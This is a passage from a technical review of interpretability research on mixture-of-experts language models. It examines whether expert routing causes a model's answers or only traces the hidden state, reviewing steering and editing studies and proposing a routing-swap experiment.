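Their measure was pass@*K*, the probability that at least one of *K* responses is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled responses are correct, the estimate is

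$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

With 40 correct responses out of 160, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 69%. The retrained router gave slightly higher pass@*K* for most values of *K* in both models, and the 95% bands did not overlap for part of the range of *K*. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a minimal demonstration that routing can affect success, not as a practical way to improve a model.

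This is evidence that a lasting change to one router can alter how often sampled answers are right. But the comparison was with the unchanged model, so it doesn't separate the benefit of better routing from the benefit of a similar amount of any training on correct solutions. Pass@*K* also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. If the 20 rollouts that ended in 308 had all ended in 418 instead, pass@*K* would be the same, although the total variation distance between the two answer distributions would be 20/64 ≈ 0.31. The published curves are averages over problems, so they don't show the effect on individual problems.

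*Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) also changes routing during generation, to make a model's responses more varied. In four models, a few selected experts had high gate weights, and the rest had low, nearly equal weights. The cut-off between the last selected expert and the first unselected one is therefore often arbitrary. The method keeps the high-weight experts and chooses randomly among the others. The researchers measured variety by having a language model compare the reasoning in several responses while ignoring their final answers, so this measure doesn't show whether the answer distribution changed.

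A limited search found no study that changes the routing on a given prompt and reports how often each answer appears before and after. Such a study could build on the recordings from *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* Researchers could pause a rollout of 17 × 24 at a "so" before the model carries the digit, insert the routing from a rollout that later ended in 308, and sample many continuations. As a control, they would insert routing from a different rollout that ended in 408. If 308 became more common only with the routing from the 308 rollout, the difference in routing would have helped produce that answer. Detecting a shift of five percentage points would take well over a thousand continuations in each condition.

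## Is routing a cause of the answer or a trace of the hidden state?

In each layer, the router calculates its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state by a fixed matrix. The hidden state therefore fully determines the routing, and the routing can't contain any information that the hidden state lacks. An expert atlas might then be only a rough picture of the hidden state, which would be the real cause of the answer.

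### The argument from geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick make this case in most detail. They begin with a limit on how far apart two tokens' router scores can be. For hidden states *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> and the router's matrix *W*,

$$\lVert Wh_1 - Wh_2 \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

where ‖*W*‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If that factor is 2 and the hidden states are 0.1 apart, the scores can be at most 0.2 apart.

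This limit is loose, because the matrix may stretch most in directions in which real hidden states hardly vary. To tighten it, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick find the few directions that contain most of the variation in a set of hidden states. With Π for the projection onto those directions, the limit becomes

$$\lVert Wh_1 - Wh_2 \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(h_1 - h_2) \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi)(h_1 - h_2) \rVert$$

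The last term is small when hidden states vary little in the remaining directions.

Across all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts, in the middle layer of five models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores. Tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. Whole texts followed the same pattern in a comparison of 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones. A web text and a mathematical text also had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection, which is a simple explanation for why atlases show different experts for different domains.

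The abstract goes further and calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The results don't support the claim that they are necessary. Two hidden states that differ only in directions that don't affect the router's scores are routed identically, however far apart they are. Similar hidden states are sufficient for similar scores, but only approximately for similar selections, since a tiny change in score near the cut-off can replace one expert with another.

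Their second result concerns load balancing. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a part μ that all tokens share and a part that differs between tokens. The shared part favors the same experts for every token. To balance the load, the router has to give μ nearly the same score for every expert, so that μ no longer affects which experts are selected. The proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes the scores are small.

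In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing penalty, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, and the router suppresses what they share. Trinity-Mini, which balances its load without such a penalty, shows no sign of this suppression. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models also had different training algorithms, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states don't become more alike with depth. If the account is right, an atlas shows only part of the hidden state, and load balancing affects what it leaves out.

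### Reading a prompt and writing a response

Routing can be hard to interpret even when we know where it comes from. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick collected 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and examined which experts three mixture-of-experts models used when processing them. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. These sets had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6 for two models' solutions to the same problem. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to two different problems, and clearly higher for one model's two solutions to the same problem.

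Routing over a whole solution therefore depends at least as much on which model wrote it as on the problem. This is compatible with the earlier finding that rollouts with the same answer have similar routing near the end, because that study only compared rollouts by the same model on the same problem.

Another experiment followed the routing from the prompt into the response. The researchers gave Ling-mini, a model that follows instructions, three kinds of paired prompts:

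- requests to explain different concepts in the same style;
- requests to explain one concept in plain or in mathematical language;
- a competition problem with instructions to solve it in different languages.

Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During the responses, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts didn't predict which pairs would diverge.

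In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b can route unrelated prompts to nearly the same experts, as it did for a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. As the model answered the exam question, its expert use moved away from that of the passage.

To test whether the unused experts mattered, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last few layers, choosing the ones that ran most often on a single paragraph they had written. Pruning the last two layers this way raised the NLL of prompts by less than 10% but raised the NLL of responses substantially. The experts that seemed dispensable on the prompt were therefore important for the response, although this comparison doesn't show whether removing other experts would have mattered less.

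The researchers suspect this happens because gpt-oss begins all its responses with much the same tokens, so the late layers would be preparing the same opening whatever the prompt is about. In support of this, they found no comparable effect in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't reason before answering, and a weaker effect in gpt-oss without its usual chat formatting. An atlas based on prompts could therefore show two subjects as a single region in late layers, even if the model uses different experts when it writes about them.

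### Different routers, equal quality

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) raises a different doubt by reporting that five routing designs led to models that predict text equally well. Its companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, gives the details. The designs differed, for instance, in whether the router selected all of a token's experts at once or in several steps. Three training runs of each design gave 15 models, and their perplexities were statistically equivalent to within one point. This result is stronger than finding no significant difference, because the test rejects differences larger than one point.

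These small models had a perplexity of about 34, so one point is about 3%. An ordinary linear router did better than two of the geometric designs in the same setting, reaching 32.8 compared with 33.9 and 34.6. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* finds the same equivalence with somewhat more complex experts, but limits its claim to language modelling. It also acknowledges that the result could fail for architectures that differ more, such as one that selects 2 of 8 full-sized experts and one that selects 12 of 1,024 tiny ones.

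Even if this result held for all models, routing could still have an effect inside a finished model. Each model's experts were trained together with its router, so sending a token to other experts after training means using experts that adapted to different inputs. Two models with the same average perplexity on ordinary text could also differ in their answers. For example, one could give 408 for 17 × 24 in 60% of rollouts and the other in 40%.

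### Changing the answer while the routing stays fixed

*RARE* presents a more direct challenge. It steers models by adding a vector to the hidden state after removing the part of the vector that would change the router's scores. Suppose a router scores two experts using the first and second numbers of a three-number hidden state. Adding the vector (2, 0, 3) would raise the first expert's score by 2. Removing that part leaves (0, 0, 3), which changes neither score. In gpt-oss-20b, the router's scores depend on at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions, so a vector in a random direction would lose only about 1% of its squared length.

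The edit can still affect later routers, because attention and the experts transform it on the way. The method therefore first runs the model without the edit and saves each hidden state *h*<sup>0</sup>. In the edited run, it corrects the hidden state *h*′ in selected layers:

$$\tilde{h} = h^0 + \Pi^{\perp}(h' - h^0)$$

Here Π<sup>⊥</sup> keeps only the directions that don't affect the router's scores. The corrected state gives exactly the same router scores as the saved state but keeps the rest of the edit. The researchers applied the correction in 20 of the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b and 37 of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

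In a check on Mixtral, an uncorrected edit moved the router's scores in the last 16 layers by a cosine distance of 0.04 to 0.12. With the method, the distance was below 0.00001 in 12 of those layers and at most 0.004 in the other four, so routing was almost unchanged.

The researchers tested six mixture-of-experts models on three tasks, two of which concern facts. One of these was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where they measured how often the true answer was the most likely of the options. The other was CounterFact, where they tried to replace one fact with a false one. The average results on these two were:

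| Measure | No steering | Standard steering | *RARE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer is the most likely option | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.6% |
| New fact is more likely than the old one | 16.8% | 28.8% | 96.3% |
| Related fact stays as it was | 85.0% | 68.8% | 22.9% |

These results show that a model's preference between answers can change a great deal while nearly the same experts run. It is unclear from them how much preserving the routing helped, because the standard method also constructs its vectors differently.

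The last row shows a serious side effect. An edit that moved the Space Needle to Rome, for example, might also make Rome the preferred answer for other landmarks in Seattle. A vector that promoted "Rome" after almost any question would score well on the second row and badly on the third, so much of the apparent success may come from making the new answer more likely regardless of the question. Both tasks compare the likelihoods of fixed answers, so they don't measure how often the model would give each answer when sampled.

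The experts may still have contributed to these changes, since the selected experts received the edited hidden state and their outputs could have changed with it. The study shows that behaviour can change while the same experts run, but not that the experts' outputs are unimportant.

*RARE* also reports that routing follows the subject of a request more than the kind of response. The researchers took coding and translation requests and added an opening that made the model refuse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routing with and without this opening was 0.010 for one task and 0.035 for the other, compared with 0.41 between coding and translation. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because routing depends partly on the words themselves, which differ between coding and translation requests but stay the same when the opening is added before them.

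### Predicting the effect of an edit

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b more precisely. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a hidden state as a sum of elements in positions:

$$h \approx M\Big(\sum_i u_i \otimes v_i\Big) + b$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is a vector for an element, such as the number 3, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is a vector for its position, such as "second number in the sum". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which ties the element to its position. Training sets these vectors, the matrix *M* and the constant *b* so that the formula's result is as close as possible to the model's real hidden states.

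To change an element, the researchers subtracted its term from the real hidden state and added the term for a different element in the same position. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. These edits gave the predicted answer 97.8% of the time. The researchers could also move an element. For example, moving "polite" should make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. Moving adjectives this way worked 98.0% of the time.

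The average success rate was 90.3% across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. The full edits covered many tokens and layers. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the token in question, replacing an element worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less well. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over several tokens.

This is strong evidence that the hidden state determines a mixture-of-experts model's answers, in a way people can partly predict. Routing may still play a role, because the edits changed the routers' inputs and some of the effect could have come from different experts running. Each edit also made the model behave as if it had received a different prompt, whereas the question about 17 × 24 is why the same prompt leads to 408 in some rollouts and 308 in others.

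### How a trace can also be a cause

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold. The room's temperature completely determines the position of the switch, so someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more by looking at the switch, but the switch still causes the heating to run. A thermometer's reading also depends completely on the temperature, but moving its needle by hand wouldn't heat the room. Showing that the temperature determines a device's state therefore doesn't show whether the device controls the heating.

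The same is true of routing. If *h* stands for the hidden states that the routers receive and *R* for the routing, then

$$P(a \mid h, R) = P(a \mid h), \qquad \text{but possibly} \qquad P(a \mid h, \text{do}(R = r)) \ne P(a \mid h)$$

The left-hand side means that once the hidden states are known, recording the routing doesn't improve a prediction of the answer *a*. The right-hand side concerns what happens when a researcher changes the routing but not the routers' inputs. The argument from geometry establishes the first statement but doesn't settle the second.

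Routing could be a cause of the answer because it decides which experts' matrices multiply the hidden state. Athmaram and colleagues found that forcing tokens onto the religion path had an effect that experts matched for frequency of use or output size did not fully reproduce. Steering left the hidden state entering the first steered layer unchanged, so the effect had to begin with the routing.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* also tests whether similar experts can replace one another. Blocking the expert for time words together with its neighbours, 100 experts in all, lowered the probability of those words by 33.4%, about as much as blocking that expert alone. If the neighbours had been compensating for the missing expert, blocking them too should have lowered the probability further.

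A cause can also be too weak to matter in ordinary use. In most of the models that Du and colleagues tested, routing was a good indicator of whether a solution step was correct but at most a weak cause of the model's verdict.

### An experiment that fixes one and changes the other

Researchers could separate the two roles by swapping the routing between two paused rollouts of 17 × 24, where rollout A seldom leads to 308 and rollout B often does. They would continue each rollout many times with its own routing at the "so" where it paused, and many times with the other's. The routers would work normally from the next token on.

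When rollout A receives B's routing, its text and everything the model computed for earlier tokens stay the same. Comparing A and B under the same forced routing shows what the rest of the context contributes. The share of continuations that end in 308 might then follow one of three patterns, shown here with invented numbers:

| What routing does | A with A's routing | A with B's routing | B with A's routing | B with B's routing |
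|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a trace | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Carries the whole difference | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Contributes part of it | 20% | 35% | 50% | 70% |

An atlas could predict the answer in all three cases, but routing at this token would help explain the answer only in the second and third. In the third case, changing the routing moves the answer by 15 points in rollout A and by 20 in rollout B. Routing's contribution therefore depends on the context and can't be described by a single percentage.

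Detecting a rise from 20% to 35% with 80% power takes about 135 continuations per condition, or 540 across the four conditions, which is feasible with a small model. Besides a control with routing from another rollout that rarely leads to 308, the experiment would need one with routing from an unrelated problem, to show how much swapping in any other routing changes the answers.

The design could still miss a real effect, because the routing at one token may matter little even if the routing over a whole sentence matters a lot. Researchers could force the routing over a longer passage, but the two rollouts would then need to contain matching tokens. They could also combine the design with the correction from *RARE*, which lets them change part of the hidden state in a single layer while keeping the routing the same.

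### Do neurons explain more than experts?

If an expert handles several unrelated things, a map of its neurons might explain more than a map of experts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) presents a neuron map for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at any moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's average loss (NLL) on text by only 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from one piece of text to the next, so this doesn't mean 92.2% of the neurons are useless. A small average rise can also hide severe harm at a few tokens, as it did when Engmann and colleagues removed experts from OLMoE.

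Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. They report that most neurons have either a single function or one with much larger effects than the others. Using only the description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For a rarely active neuron, that accuracy would still produce many false positives. If 3% of passages activate the neuron and the model is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 37% of the passages it picks out will activate the neuron.

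A harder test switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with values that a model guessed from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The result covers only strong activations, but it links the description to an effect on the model, a link that most labels for experts lack.

Other recent work on neurons concerns dense models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, examined 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL and estimated that about 70% have one main meaning. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a newer dense model, his estimate was roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These percentages don't measure the same thing, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating them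 as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, so researchers may be able to trace an output to a manageable number of parts without training a second network.

Routing still matters in a neuron-level map of a mixture-of-experts model, because each routed neuron belongs to an expert and can be active only when the router selects that expert. A neuron map can show what a selected expert contributes, and could also separate two unrelated uses of the same expert, which routing mass adds together.

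The same question applies to neurons, since the hidden state also determines their activations. Knowing what single neurons do may not be enough. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted by Hindustan Times, worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could play a different role in combination with others. An answer that takes hundreds of tokens to write depends on many such combinations, and a good description of each neuron doesn't by itself predict how often the model will answer 308.
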